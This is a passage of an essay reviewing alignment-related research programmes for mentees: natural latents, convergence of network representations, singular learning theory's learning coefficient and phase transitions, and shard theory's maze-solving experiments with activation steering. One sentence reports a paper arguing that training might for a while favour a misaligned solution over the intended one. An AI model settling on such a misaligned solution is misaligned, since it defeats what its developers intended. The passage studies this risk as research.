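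Studying physical systems doesn't necessarily give quicker feedback. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid flow, hoping eventually to build a much better simulator, but had nothing notable to report by the end of the year. One commenter on the 2025 plan thought the problem was their approach of jumping from a few examples straight to a general theory, lumping together cases that might need separate treatment, such as a particular tree and the category of trees.

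Wentworth and Lorell's next advance was a theorem, which they posted in August 2025 as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They wanted to prove that whenever a "stochastic" natural latent exists, a "deterministic" one does too, with errors that are not much larger. In an example from the comments, the temperature affects both whether your mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent if, once you have seen the mirror, your skin tells you hardly anything more about the temperature, even though you still don't know exactly what it is. A deterministic natural latent is a variable that you can work out from either clue. If the mirror fogs and goose pimples appear in about the same temperature range, one such variable is whether the temperature is in that range.

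Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof, and Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it. In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, Lorell produced a new proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that the deterministic errors add up to at most 1,771 times the stochastic ones. Further work with AI soon lowered this factor to 698 and then to 96. Numerical experiments suggest that the true value is close to 2.

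The size of that number affects whether the theorem is useful on data. Suppose the stochastic errors for the mirror and the skin add up to 0.01 bits. With a factor of 1,771, the deterministic errors could be as large as 17.7 bits. That bound guarantees nothing, because two yes-or-no clues can share at most one bit, so even a latent that never changes would have an error of at most one bit. A factor of 96 gives a bound of 0.96 bits, which is hardly better. A factor of 2 would give 0.02 bits, which is small enough to be useful.

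The theorem could then help with experiments on networks. Stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to look for in a dataset, by searching for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. A researcher could run the same search on a network's activations, and the theorem would guarantee a cleaner variable nearby. Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to support nearly all their later work on natural latents. One person who helped extend the proof in 2026 enjoyed the challenge but didn't think it particularly important for the wider research.

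### Networks that agree with one another

Meanwhile, other researchers had collected much more evidence about convergence. The best-known version of the idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) summarises it as the claim that networks trained on large and diverse datasets tend to converge on the same representations, while those trained on smaller datasets each have their own flaws. He also notes that a good deal of later work disputes whether this always holds.

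"The same representation" needs some explanation. A network represents each image or sentence as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Two networks rarely use the same coordinates, but one cloud of points may be a rotated copy of the other. If R is a rotation, then for any two points *x* and *y*

|Rx − Ry| = |x − y|

so both networks agree about how far apart any two things are. Such networks could still differ completely in what each single unit responds to. (A rotation is also what hid mixing from the digit score in the modularity experiment.)

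*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) turns the conjecture into a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which are networks that learn from pairs of inputs by predicting the representation of one from the other. If each pair consists of two observations of the same scene, JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data, such as text and images, learn the same representation up to a rotation. When the pairs don't fully meet this condition, the theorem limits how much their representations can differ. LeCun treats ordinary language models, which predict the next token, as JEPAs with bad pairs, because each pair is two parts of a single document.

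Text networks trained on good pairs needed 42 times fewer samples than ones trained on next-token prediction to reach the same level of agreement with image networks. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters agreed with two well-known image networks better than any language model in the comparison, including models with up to 72 billion parameters, more than 600 times as many. LeCun also found a formula for how agreement grows. It predicted the outcomes of unseen training runs to within the variation between random starting points, which is a much more precise standard than "similar".

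The setup resembles natural latents in that two captions of one photograph are a little like the two halves of the coin flips, and what they share is the scene. But agreement between networks does not establish mediation or redundancy. A researcher would have to test mediation by checking whether the captions become independent once the shared representation is known, and redundancy by checking whether either caption alone is enough to recover that representation.

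Agreement is also far from complete. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) used a small set of dimensions to describe how 162 image networks group objects, then estimated how often each dimension reappeared across networks. Some were nearly universal, while others were specific to particular models. The universal dimensions were easier for people to interpret and had more to do with concepts. Networks with more of them also better predicted people's similarity judgements and the activity in a visual area of the macaque brain. This is some of the best evidence for human-compatibility. But differences in architecture, training objective, data, size and performance did not explain which dimensions became universal, which is a problem for the view that networks converge simply because they get bigger and better.

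The agreement between networks may come partly from how they are trained. Wentworth attributes it to the world, which has only so many good summaries. Ziyin and Chuang proved that two deep linear networks, a simple kind of network, will learn the same representation up to a rotation in every pair of layers, even if their sizes and training data differ. Yet most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss do not match in this way. The networks agree because stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, finds the ones that do. If large networks behave the same way, some of the observed convergence comes from how people train networks, and a mind produced in another way might not share it. The proof also suggests at least six ways in which the agreement can break down.

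### What would count against the hypothesis

Some defenders of Wentworth's research cite the Platonic results as a sign that he is roughly right about today's AI. One critic wanted a more direct test, such as a method for identifying the abstractions inside a language model like GPT-2. The defenders and the critic were addressing different claims. The Platonic results are evidence about universality, but many networks can share representations even if none of them contains natural latents.

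Even universality is hard to refute, because Wentworth doesn't expect every system to use every abstraction. His example is a prehistoric tribe near the equator that never develops a concept of snow. People also use different abstractions when they live in the same surroundings. One commenter described Polynesian navigators who follow the position of an imagined island against the stars, and who find modern sailors' maps as baffling as the sailors find their method. Another critic, told that the hypothesis was really about the distribution of environments, asked what could be strong evidence against it if systems that had failed to converge didn't count.

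Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete gives part of an answer. A person may or may not have the concept of snow, but two people shouldn't have concepts of snow that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with a gear that has a speed and a temperature. If abstractions are discrete, a system tracks the speed, the temperature or both; otherwise, it could track any mixture of the two.

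A small calculation shows why the environment matters. Suppose a linear network has to compress its information about the gear into one number, then use that number to predict two targets, with weight *w* on the first and 1 − *w* on the second. Assume also that speed and temperature vary independently and on the same scale. In one environment, the first target is the speed and the second is the temperature. To minimise squared error, the network should pass on only the speed if *w* is above ½ and only the temperature if it is below, so the best number changes abruptly as *w* crosses ½. In another environment, the first target is the speed and the second is the speed plus the temperature. The best number then changes smoothly from one target to the other as *w* changes. At *w* = ½ it is proportional to about 0.85 times the speed plus 0.53 times the temperature.

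So a single network with a blended concept wouldn't refute Wentworth's claim, because its environment might be unusual. The claim would be in doubt if most realistic environments were like the second one. The simulations he proposed in 2021 could help test this, and a mentee who ran them would have to decide in advance how many such environments would lead them to give up the claim.

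## Singular learning theory: predictions about how networks change during training

Singular learning theory can give a mentee a number to check, which the natural abstraction hypothesis rarely does. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, and his students developed the theory over about twenty years. Around 2020, Daniel Murfet and colleagues at the University of Melbourne began working out what it implies about neural networks. The theory's central prediction is that a learner starts with a simple, rather inaccurate solution and switches abruptly to a more complex and accurate one once it has seen a certain amount of data, which a short formula gives.

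### Counting the good settings near a minimum

Suppose a network has only two parameters, and near its best setting the loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below some tolerance ε form a disc of area πε, so halving the tolerance halves the area. If the second parameter has no effect, the loss is just w₁² and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε. Halving the tolerance then leaves 71 percent of the area. In general, the volume of settings within ε of the minimum behaves like

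V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

when ε is small. Here *c* is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. (The full law can also include a power of log(1/ε).) The disc has an LLC of 1 and the strip has an LLC of ½.

Each parameter that the data determine in the ordinary way, with the loss rising as w², adds a half to the LLC. A direction in which the loss rises only as w⁴ adds a quarter, and a parameter with no effect adds nothing. Classical statistics assumes that the data determine every parameter in the ordinary way, which would make the LLC of every solution half the number of parameters. Neural networks violate this assumption. In many of them, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the outputs exactly the same.

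*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) also interprets the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. Halving the error tolerance leaves about a millionth of the parameter volume when the LLC is 20, and about a billionth when it is 30.

### Why the more accurate solution has to wait

A Bayesian learner doesn't choose one setting of the parameters. It starts with a prior, which gives every setting some probability, and each data point shifts probability towards the settings that predicted it well. After *n* points, the weight of a setting *w* is its prior probability φ(w) times exp(−nL(w)), where the loss L is the average negative log-probability that the network gave to the data. The free energy of a region of settings is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight:

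F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability.

Let L* be the lowest loss in the region. Settings with a loss much more than 1/n above L* have very little weight, so the total is roughly exp(−nL*) times the volume of settings within 1/n of the best one. By the volume law, that volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking logarithms gives

F ≈ nL* + λ log n

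with natural logarithms throughout. Since *n* grows much faster than log *n*, accuracy eventually matters more than simplicity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.110 and an LLC of 20, and a complex one has a loss of 0.100 and an LLC of 30.

| Data points | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 248 | 307 |
| 9,118 | 1,185 | 1,185 |
| 20,000 | 2,398 | 2,297 |

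The two are equal when 0.010n = 10 log n, which happens near n = 9,100. Around that point, only about 520 more data points shift the odds from ten to one in favour of the simple solution to ten to one against it.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to describe a danger for alignment. If the developers intended the complex solution and the simple one is misaligned, training might favour the misaligned solution for a while, even though the intended one fits the data better.

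### What the prediction takes for granted

To turn this into a claim about a trained network, a theorist needs several additional assumptions. The biggest is that gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning, with more training steps corresponding to more data. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview, Murfet said that nobody had rigorously justified this assumption. He regards it as a guess that researchers can test.

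The formula also leaves out constants, such as each region's prior probability. In the example above, a prior that favoured the simple solution by a factor of 22,000 would move the switch only from 9,100 to about 10,200 data points. The constants matter much more when the switch comes after a few hundred data points.

The theorist must also have found the right two solutions, and the loss must have the flat directions the calculation assumes. For most networks, nobody knows how to calculate the LLC, so the theorist has to trust an estimate.

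### How to estimate the LLC

Lau and colleagues start from the trained parameters w* and let them wander. At each step, the computer moves the parameters slightly downhill on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls them back towards w* as if by a spring. This procedure is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. The estimate compares the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

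λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at w*)

For n = 10,000, the first factor is about 1,086. If the average loss nearby is 0.0184 higher than at w*, the estimate is 20. The parameters can drift in a flat direction without raising the loss, so a network with many flat directions gets a low estimate.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions, because mathematicians know their true LLCs. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. The researchers also tested ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and found that training choices that tend to improve accuracy on new images, such as smaller batches, lowered the estimated LLC. Nobody knows ResNet18's true LLC, so its estimates are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

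Theorists are slowly adding to the known values of the learning coefficient. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact formulas for shallow networks with quadratic units, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for a more familiar type of network. Neither paper covers networks similar to language models.

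### From a pentagon to a hexagon

The best test of the formula is on a tiny network. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six. Only one input is on at a time. The network has an arrow in the plane for each input, which takes two parameters, and six further parameters bring the total to 18.

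Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero in every direction. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six point to the corners of a hexagon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon's LLC is 1.5 higher because it constrains three more parameters, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias.

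They also included a constant for the prior, which favours the pentagon because its parameters are smaller. The pentagon should then give way to the hexagon when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.7535

which gives n = 601. They drew samples from the Bayesian posterior for ten datasets of each size and counted the corners. The switch happened between 600 and 700 data points.

This is a success for the theory, and a classical statistician would have got it wrong. Counting all 18 parameters as pinned down in both solutions would make the log *n* terms cancel and, with the same constant, put the switch near 134. The figure of 601 is a derived prediction because it came from the theory, not from a fit to the samples. The choice of constant weakens the prediction a little, since the formula gives about 445 without it and Chen and colleagues describe such constants as poorly understood. They assumed that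 the prior was the main contribution to the constant, and their paper doesn't establish that they decided this before seeing any samples.

All of that concerns Bayesian learning. When Chen and colleagues trained the same network by gradient descent, its loss often plateaued at values that matched the polygons they had identified. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated LLC jumped. That fits the theory, but researchers had already seen networks move from simple to complex solutions in other settings and had other explanations for it, so this result is weaker evidence for SLT in particular.

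The network never went from the pentagon to the hexagon during training, even though the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to one in favour of the hexagon for a training set of 1,000 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step may be possible but unlikely at any given moment. They propose only a one-way connection, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Whenever gradient descent moves from one solution to another, there should be a Bayesian switch between the same two, but some Bayesian switches may never happen in training.

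The missing hexagon therefore does not count against the hypothesis. It would count against the hypothesis if training moved to a solution with both lower loss and lower LLC, because (constants aside) a Bayesian learner would have preferred that solution from the start.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, studied two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One was a language model with about three million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and had to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training and used its plateaus, where it briefly stopped changing, to divide each training run into five stages. They then looked for what the network had learned in each stage.

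| Stage of the language model | Training steps | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | To predict each token from the one before |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Parts that look back at the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Parts that continue a repeated pattern |
| 5 | After 17,000 | Nothing significant that they could find |

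Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC mainly as an instrument. SLT had led them to expect stages, but not these particular stages at these times, and they interpreted each stage after finding it. A language model is almost always learning something, so a researcher with enough measures could probably find a change to match any boundary. The similar divisions across separate training runs give some protection against this. A harder test would have been to mix the real boundaries with random ones and ask someone which matched the changes better.

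SLT didn't lead Hoogland and colleagues to expect one of their results. The LLC fell during the language model's third stage and the regression model's third and fourth, while the regression model's predictions for typical inputs kept improving. These changes look like the moves to lower loss and lower complexity that would threaten the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Hoogland and colleagues note that many of the regression model's weights shrank to zero, which would leave other parameters with no effect. That may well be the reason, but it accommodates a result they had already seen, and they describe a full theoretical account as an open problem.

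These stages may not be moves between two separate solutions, in which case the hypothesis doesn't apply to them. A mentor would want the mentee to say how to tell whether a stage is such a move before looking at another LLC curve.

### A general solution that comes and goes

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues came closer to deriving a prediction about gradient descent. They trained transformers with about 2.65 million parameters to predict the next answer in a list of examples generated by a hidden linear rule. The rules in the training data came from a fixed set of M rules.

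A network can do this by memorising the M rules and working out which one applies, or by using ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. Memorising is more accurate on the training data, but as M grows, its accuracy advantage shrinks and it should require a more complex network. Carroll and colleagues derived three expectations from the free-energy formula. With few rules, the network should go straight to memorising. With an intermediate number, it should learn the general method first and abandon it later. With many, it should learn the general method and keep using it until training ends.

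That is what happened. Networks trained on up to 128 rules ended up memorising, though those trained on between 16 and 128 approached the general method first. Networks trained on 362 or more stayed with the general method. But other researchers had already reported both the temporary approach to the general method and the threshold, so Carroll and colleagues were explaining known results on these points.

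Their LLC measurements were a fresher test. If the explanation is right, the memorising networks' LLC should increase with M and overtake the general method's at about the point where the detour begins. It did both. If it had stayed lower, the formula would not have explained the detour. Carroll and colleagues hadn't set a threshold, though, and the memorising networks' LLC unexpectedly levelled off above 32 rules. They suspect that those networks hadn't memorised the rules completely.

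The other mismatch occurs when there are many rules. Memorising is always slightly more accurate, so a Bayesian learner would eventually switch to it regardless of the number of rules, but the networks above the threshold showed no sign of switching. They may have needed more training or more capacity, or gradient descent may differ from Bayesian learning here. Nobody knows how many data points a training step is equivalent to, so we can't use the formula to work out how long to wait before counting this as a failure.

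### Attention heads and computer code

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied the LLC to parts of a network, including individual attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To estimate a head's LLC, they varied its weights and held all the others fixed. They could also measure the loss on a different kind of text.

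In a small language model, heads that did similar jobs had similar LLC curves over training. Heads with simple jobs, such as matching brackets, tended to end with a low LLC, and those that had memorised many phrases ended with a high one. Wang and colleagues say it wasn't obvious beforehand how the LLC would relate to a head's job, so they found this pattern by measuring the LLC and hadn't predicted it.

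They did make predictions about computer code. Induction heads continue repeated patterns, so if "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared in a text, an induction head helps predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. Code is full of repetition, so an induction head's LLC should be higher on code than on ordinary training text. The LLC of a head that has memorised phrases which are rare in code should be lower on code. Both predictions were correct.

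The model had two induction heads with almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. They switched off each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. With this head off, those predictions involved more punctuation and special characters.

It's a good sequence for a mentee to copy because the last step uses a method unrelated to the LLC. However, judging whether examples look like code is somewhat subjective. The predictions also don't rely on the free-energy formula. Anyone who believed that the LLC measures how much a head matters for some kind of text would have made the same predictions, so they support the LLC as a measuring tool more than SLT's account of learning.

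### Billions of parameters

In the last two years, the same researchers have applied these methods to much larger networks. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) combined a theoretical principle about description length with experiments on compressing networks. The LLC's definition suggests a connection to compressibility, since a network with a low LLC needs fewer bits to specify its parameters to a given accuracy. *Patterning* (2026) uses the LLC as a target to shape which of several equally accurate algorithms a network learns. This is a promising way to test the theory, because the researcher has to choose the outcome in advance.

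Researchers have applied the LLC and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model (a network that scores other models' outputs) with 9 billion. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out that nobody had compared the LLC with an independently found mechanism at this scale. All three are at the University of California, Los Angeles, outside the group that developed these methods.

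They studied Pythia-1B, a language model with saved copies from 154 points in training, on the task of closing nested brackets. They first identified the relevant circuit without using SLT, by changing or removing components and observing the effect. It contained 26 of the model's 144 components. They then tested whether the geometry of the loss around each component changed when that component's importance changed.

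The median correlation between the two kinds of change was 0.51 for total curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises when a component's weights change. Ji and colleagues had derived this connection from theory, but much of the correlation reflected a trend across the whole model. It was still 0.50 when they compared each component's curvature with the median importance of all the components.

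Another measure counts the directions the data pin down, which makes it more like the LLC. Its correlation with importance was 0.47 outside the circuit but only 0.09 inside it, where the researchers knew most about what the components did. They explain that circuit components became more important by acting more strongly in directions the data had already pinned down. The correlation between the components' estimated LLCs and their importance at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

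Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual estimator. In Pythia-1B, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. A stronger spring kept the weights close but made the estimate depend only on the spring. If the same happens in other large models, the published estimates aren't really local. When they kept the weights within a region where the predictions stayed the same, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly the whole estimate, and the next correction was typically about 0.03 percent.

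### Does SLT explain generalisation?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) doubted that SLT was very significant, especially as an explanation of generalisation, or how well a network does on data it wasn't trained on. Even if the free-energy formula correctly predicted when a learner would switch from the simple solution to the complex one, we still wouldn't know which solution behaves well in a new situation. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, the networks that switch move from the general method to one that copes less well with new rules.

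Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that there is a gap between what people want from a theory of deep learning, such as results about finite amounts of data, and what SLT currently provides. He thought the post could have started with a table comparing the two. He also argued that the post's alternative explanation could count as part of SLT, since it concerns how singular models learn. Another defender, commenting under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepted that some points still needed proper mathematical treatment but felt that SLT had already removed most of the mystery.

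Foré's table would be a useful exercise for a mentee. His second reply is less helpful, because if any successful explanation of how networks learn counts as part of SLT, it is hard to say what SLT rules out.

### Realistic amounts of data

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the formula is correct for a fixed network with unlimited data. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that this is "true but boring" for realistic networks. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee the prediction grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. The formula also requires exactly flat directions, and almost any imperfection in the network or the data will curve them slightly.

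Suppose moving a distance w in some direction raises the loss by only a millionth of w². With a thousand data points, this direction is indistinguishable from a flat one, but with a billion its curvature is detectable and it adds a half to the estimated LLC. If a network has thousands of such directions with widely varying curvatures, the estimate keeps rising as the data grow and doesn't level off at any realistic dataset size.

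Ji and colleagues found something like this in Pythia-1B. They varied how heavily their calculation weighted the loss, which has much the same effect as varying the amount of data. Over the upper part of their range, increasing the weight a hundredfold multiplied the number of pinned-down directions by about fifteen. There was no gap between the steep directions and the nearly flat ones.

Vaintrob makes a similar point about splitting a weight matrix from a real network into a product of two smaller matrices. SLT gives a clean answer if most of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero. In practice, the *i*-th largest singular value is often roughly proportional to i^(−0.4), so the thousandth is still about 6 percent as large as the first, and any cut-off for treating values as zero is arbitrary. Vaintrob reports that the SLT formula doesn't even get the rate of growth right. Lau and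 colleagues' success with linear networks doesn't resolve this problem, since they built those networks to have known solutions.

His other example is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder, as on a clock face. Physicists' mean-field theory, which treats each unit as responding to the average effect of all the others, gives exact predictions about Bayesian learning on this task, and experiments have confirmed them. In this theory, each unit's weights behave like random draws from a fixed distribution, and the free energy doesn't come from the region around any single solution. Because the comparison is with Bayesian learning, a defender of SLT can't blame the mismatch on gradient descent.

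Vaintrob is mainly concerned with networks that have a great many parameters, so the success with the pentagon and hexagon doesn't refute him either. That network had 18 parameters and switched after about 600 data points, more than 30 per parameter. Murfet said in the AXRP interview that theory alone can't settle how far the prediction extends, and that its relevance to very large models was still unclear.

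Vaintrob admires much of the experimental work and thinks the estimated LLC measures something real that physicists would call a heat capacity, but he objects to treating the experiments as confirmation of SLT. His objection seems right for the attention heads, where the predictions would have been the same under another theory of what the LLC measures. It is wrong for the polygons, because Chen and colleagues used the coefficients to calculate when the switch would happen.

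### Optimisers that search locally

Two examples support the commenter's objection that gradient descent uses only information from around the current parameters. In the toy model, training never went from the pentagon to the hexagon. In the regression task, networks trained on many rules never left the general method. A Bayesian learner would eventually have moved in both cases.

Chen and colleagues reply that Bayesian learning and gradient descent still share a loss landscape. The critical points where Bayesian probability concentrates can also slow gradient descent, and they did in the toy model. So far, SLT has been better at identifying where training pauses than at predicting whether it will resume.

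A mentee could test this in the toy model by starting gradient descent at the pentagon, adding different amounts of noise, and recording how often it reaches the hexagon. If a little more noise is enough for it to reach the hexagon often, the obstacle is probably a barrier between the two solutions. The mentee would need to set the range of noise beforehand, because with enough noise the network will reach almost any solution.

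### Who did the theory and who ran the experiments

Hoogland was a MATS mentee before he became a mentor there, but the paper on developmental stages credits a different programme, the AI Futures Fellowship, with supporting part of his work and George Wang's. According to its contribution statement, Murfet had the idea of using the LLC to divide training into stages. Hoogland led the coding and experiments for the regression model, and Wang led them for the language model. In the paper by Urdshals and colleagues, Urdshals led the experiments, Edmund Lau developed the theory and Murfet led the project. Both divisions of labour are closer to Wentworth's pairing of theorists with experimentalists than to a theorist testing a prediction alone.

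Students also did some of this research. Zhongtian Chen and Lau were students at the University of Melbourne and contributed equally to the work on polygons. Liam Carroll wrote a master's thesis there in 2021 on phase transitions in neural networks, and in 2025 he was first author of the paper on the general method that appears and then disappears during training. That paper is the closest of all this work to what a mentor would be asking for, because it goes from the free-energy formula to three expectations about trained networks and then measures the quantities involved. There is no mention in the paper of whether anyone had asked for this.

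## Two comparison cases: maze-solving agents and belief states in transformers

One MATS team did write down its forecasts. In early 2023, Alex Turner, first author of the paper on optimal policies and power, was mentoring Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer in a stream on shard theory. They studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes, and each of them separately recorded predictions throughout the project so that hindsight wouldn't distort their memory of what they had expected.

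Shard theory is an informal account of how training gives an agent its drives. AXRP (2023), in an interview with Quintin Pope, one of the theory's leading researchers, describes it as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning have in common. For example, a baby who grabs a juice pouch and enjoys the juice becomes more likely to grab the next pouch in view, and later learns to turn around for a pouch that is out of sight. The theory holds that a learner acquires many such drives, called shards, and that each is most active in situations like those in which it used to bring reward. The rival view is that an agent pursues one goal in every situation.

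### Forecasts about a mouse

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the 3.5-million-parameter network by rewarding it whenever the mouse reached the cheese. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the network sees a picture of the whole maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, but in the tests it could be anywhere. Many mazes have a fork, which the team called the decision square, where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner.

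The team finished its first experiments before releasing any results. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, then used *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to ask readers how the mouse would behave and how likely various findings about the network were. He promised to publish the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches. A handful of readers, including one who had already talked to the team about its results, replied with numbers.

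| Question | Readers' forecasts | What the team reported | Could the answer favour shard theory over a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the team conclude that the network combines a cheese-seeking part and a corner-seeking part? | 60 to 85 percent | Yes, but its goals are richer than those two | Barely, since most readers expected a yes |
| Does the network have one objective, several goals that depend on context, or something weirder? | 10/60/30, 10/20/70 and 80/15/5 percent | Several goals | Only if both sides agree how to tell these apart |
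| Does straight-line distance to the cheese matter when walking distance stays the same? | 70 percent (one reader) | Yes in the main network, unclear in others | Yes |
| Can editing at most 0.01 percent of activations by hand send the mouse to a range of places in three-quarters of mazes? | 1 to 40 percent | Partly | No, since a mouse with one goal could be just as easy to redirect |

The first question was poorly worded because it asked what the team would conclude rather than what the network was like. One reader answered "conclude what you want" instead of giving a number. The team's own expectations also misled them. Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) admit in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* that they had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and so dismissed mazes where the mouse did something else as exceptions. They noticed the mistake only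 late in the project.

The question about distance was the best test. Suppose the mouse simply wants cheese, and sooner rather than later. With the usual discount factor γ for each step of delay, cheese that is *d* steps away is worth

10γᵈ

because the reward for cheese was 10. Two pieces of cheese that are both twelve steps away are worth the same, even if one is just behind a wall and the other is on the far side of the maze. A shard theorist would expect the mouse to treat them differently. In training, the mouse had usually been close to the cheese in the picture when it moved towards it and got rewarded, so cheese that looks close should attract it more. Turner had proposed checking this before the project began.

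The project's paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese in about 5,200 mazes with a decision square. The predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. For a given walking distance, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was further away in a straight line, as Turner had predicted.

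However, the effect is weak. Leaving out straight-line distance lowered accuracy only to 81.7 percent, and made no difference in a second batch of runs. The paper also covers 13 networks, including the main one, each trained with a different size of cheese region. The coefficient for straight-line distance was within 0.05 of zero in five of them and had the wrong sign in another. Turner later said he should not have made this effect a headline result.

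The strongest influence was how close the cheese was to the top-right corner. Shard theory suggests this too, but one reader had already assigned it a probability of 90 percent. Even if a shard theorist had said 95 percent, the result would provide less than a tenth of a bit of evidence for shard theory over that reader's view.

### Steering the mouse

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. The team found that 11 of them had high values wherever the cheese was. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive number often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze, most reliably towards the top right. Turner was so eager to try this that he did not record a forecast first.

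Mini and colleagues also replaced the values in all 11 channels with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

This shows that the channels carry information about where the cheese is, but a mouse with a single goal would need that information too, and would also walk to the wrong square if someone edited its map. A commenter asked why the team described one of these channels as part of the mouse's motivation and not as its belief about the cheese. Turner replied that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple computations like these, and that changing where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is counts as changing its cheese-seeking drive. That makes the result compatible with shard theory but not evidence for it. A more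 promising reply was that different channels seemed to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Measuring those conditions would have been a better test, because a mouse with one fixed goal has no obvious need for several triggers.

The project did lead to one impressive forecast. The team subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations while the network was running, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Early in the project, Turner gave a 60 percent chance that similar arithmetic could change a language model's values without retraining, and researchers soon began steering language models this way. He based the forecast on seeing the method work in a few mazes rather than deriving it from shard theory.

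One reader of the forecasting post asked whether the team had also written down what it would expect if particular assumptions were true or false. Without those conditional predictions, the reader pointed out, people can explain away a wrong forecast and keep the assumptions they are most attached to.

### Is shard theory a theory?

In 2024, Richard Ngo objected that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thought it mostly restates what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that a network is a set of heuristics. He also thought its supporters were so determined to reject the picture of a rational maximiser that they had neglected the most interesting question, how simple heuristics might combine into an agent that pursues long-term goals. Similarly, Fabien Roger didn't think an account in which shards judge how good a situation is predicted anything different from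 one in which a neural network does.

Turner replied that people who talk about heuristics usually mean a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas he means heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence. He said he had more to write about the theory but had burned out. Before going further, he had also wanted evidence that real networks develop several situational drives. On another occasion, he conceded that calling it a theory may have been a mistake, though he thought it made some informal predictions.

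The forecasts mostly support Ngo. Several readers predicted, without needing shard theory, that the mouse would head for the top right and turn aside for nearby cheese. The exception is the prediction about straight-line distance, because Turner made it early and a common rival view implies the opposite.

One commenter on the maze results tried to set up a test of competing predictions. The commenter expected DreamerV3, a newer training method, to produce a mouse that finds the cheese far more often, and would have bet at even odds on a rate above 90 percent. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that, so the two at least disagreed about a measurable result. But it isn't clear that Turner's answer followed from shard theory, and he said he didn't know the method well.

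### Calculating what a perfect predictor must believe

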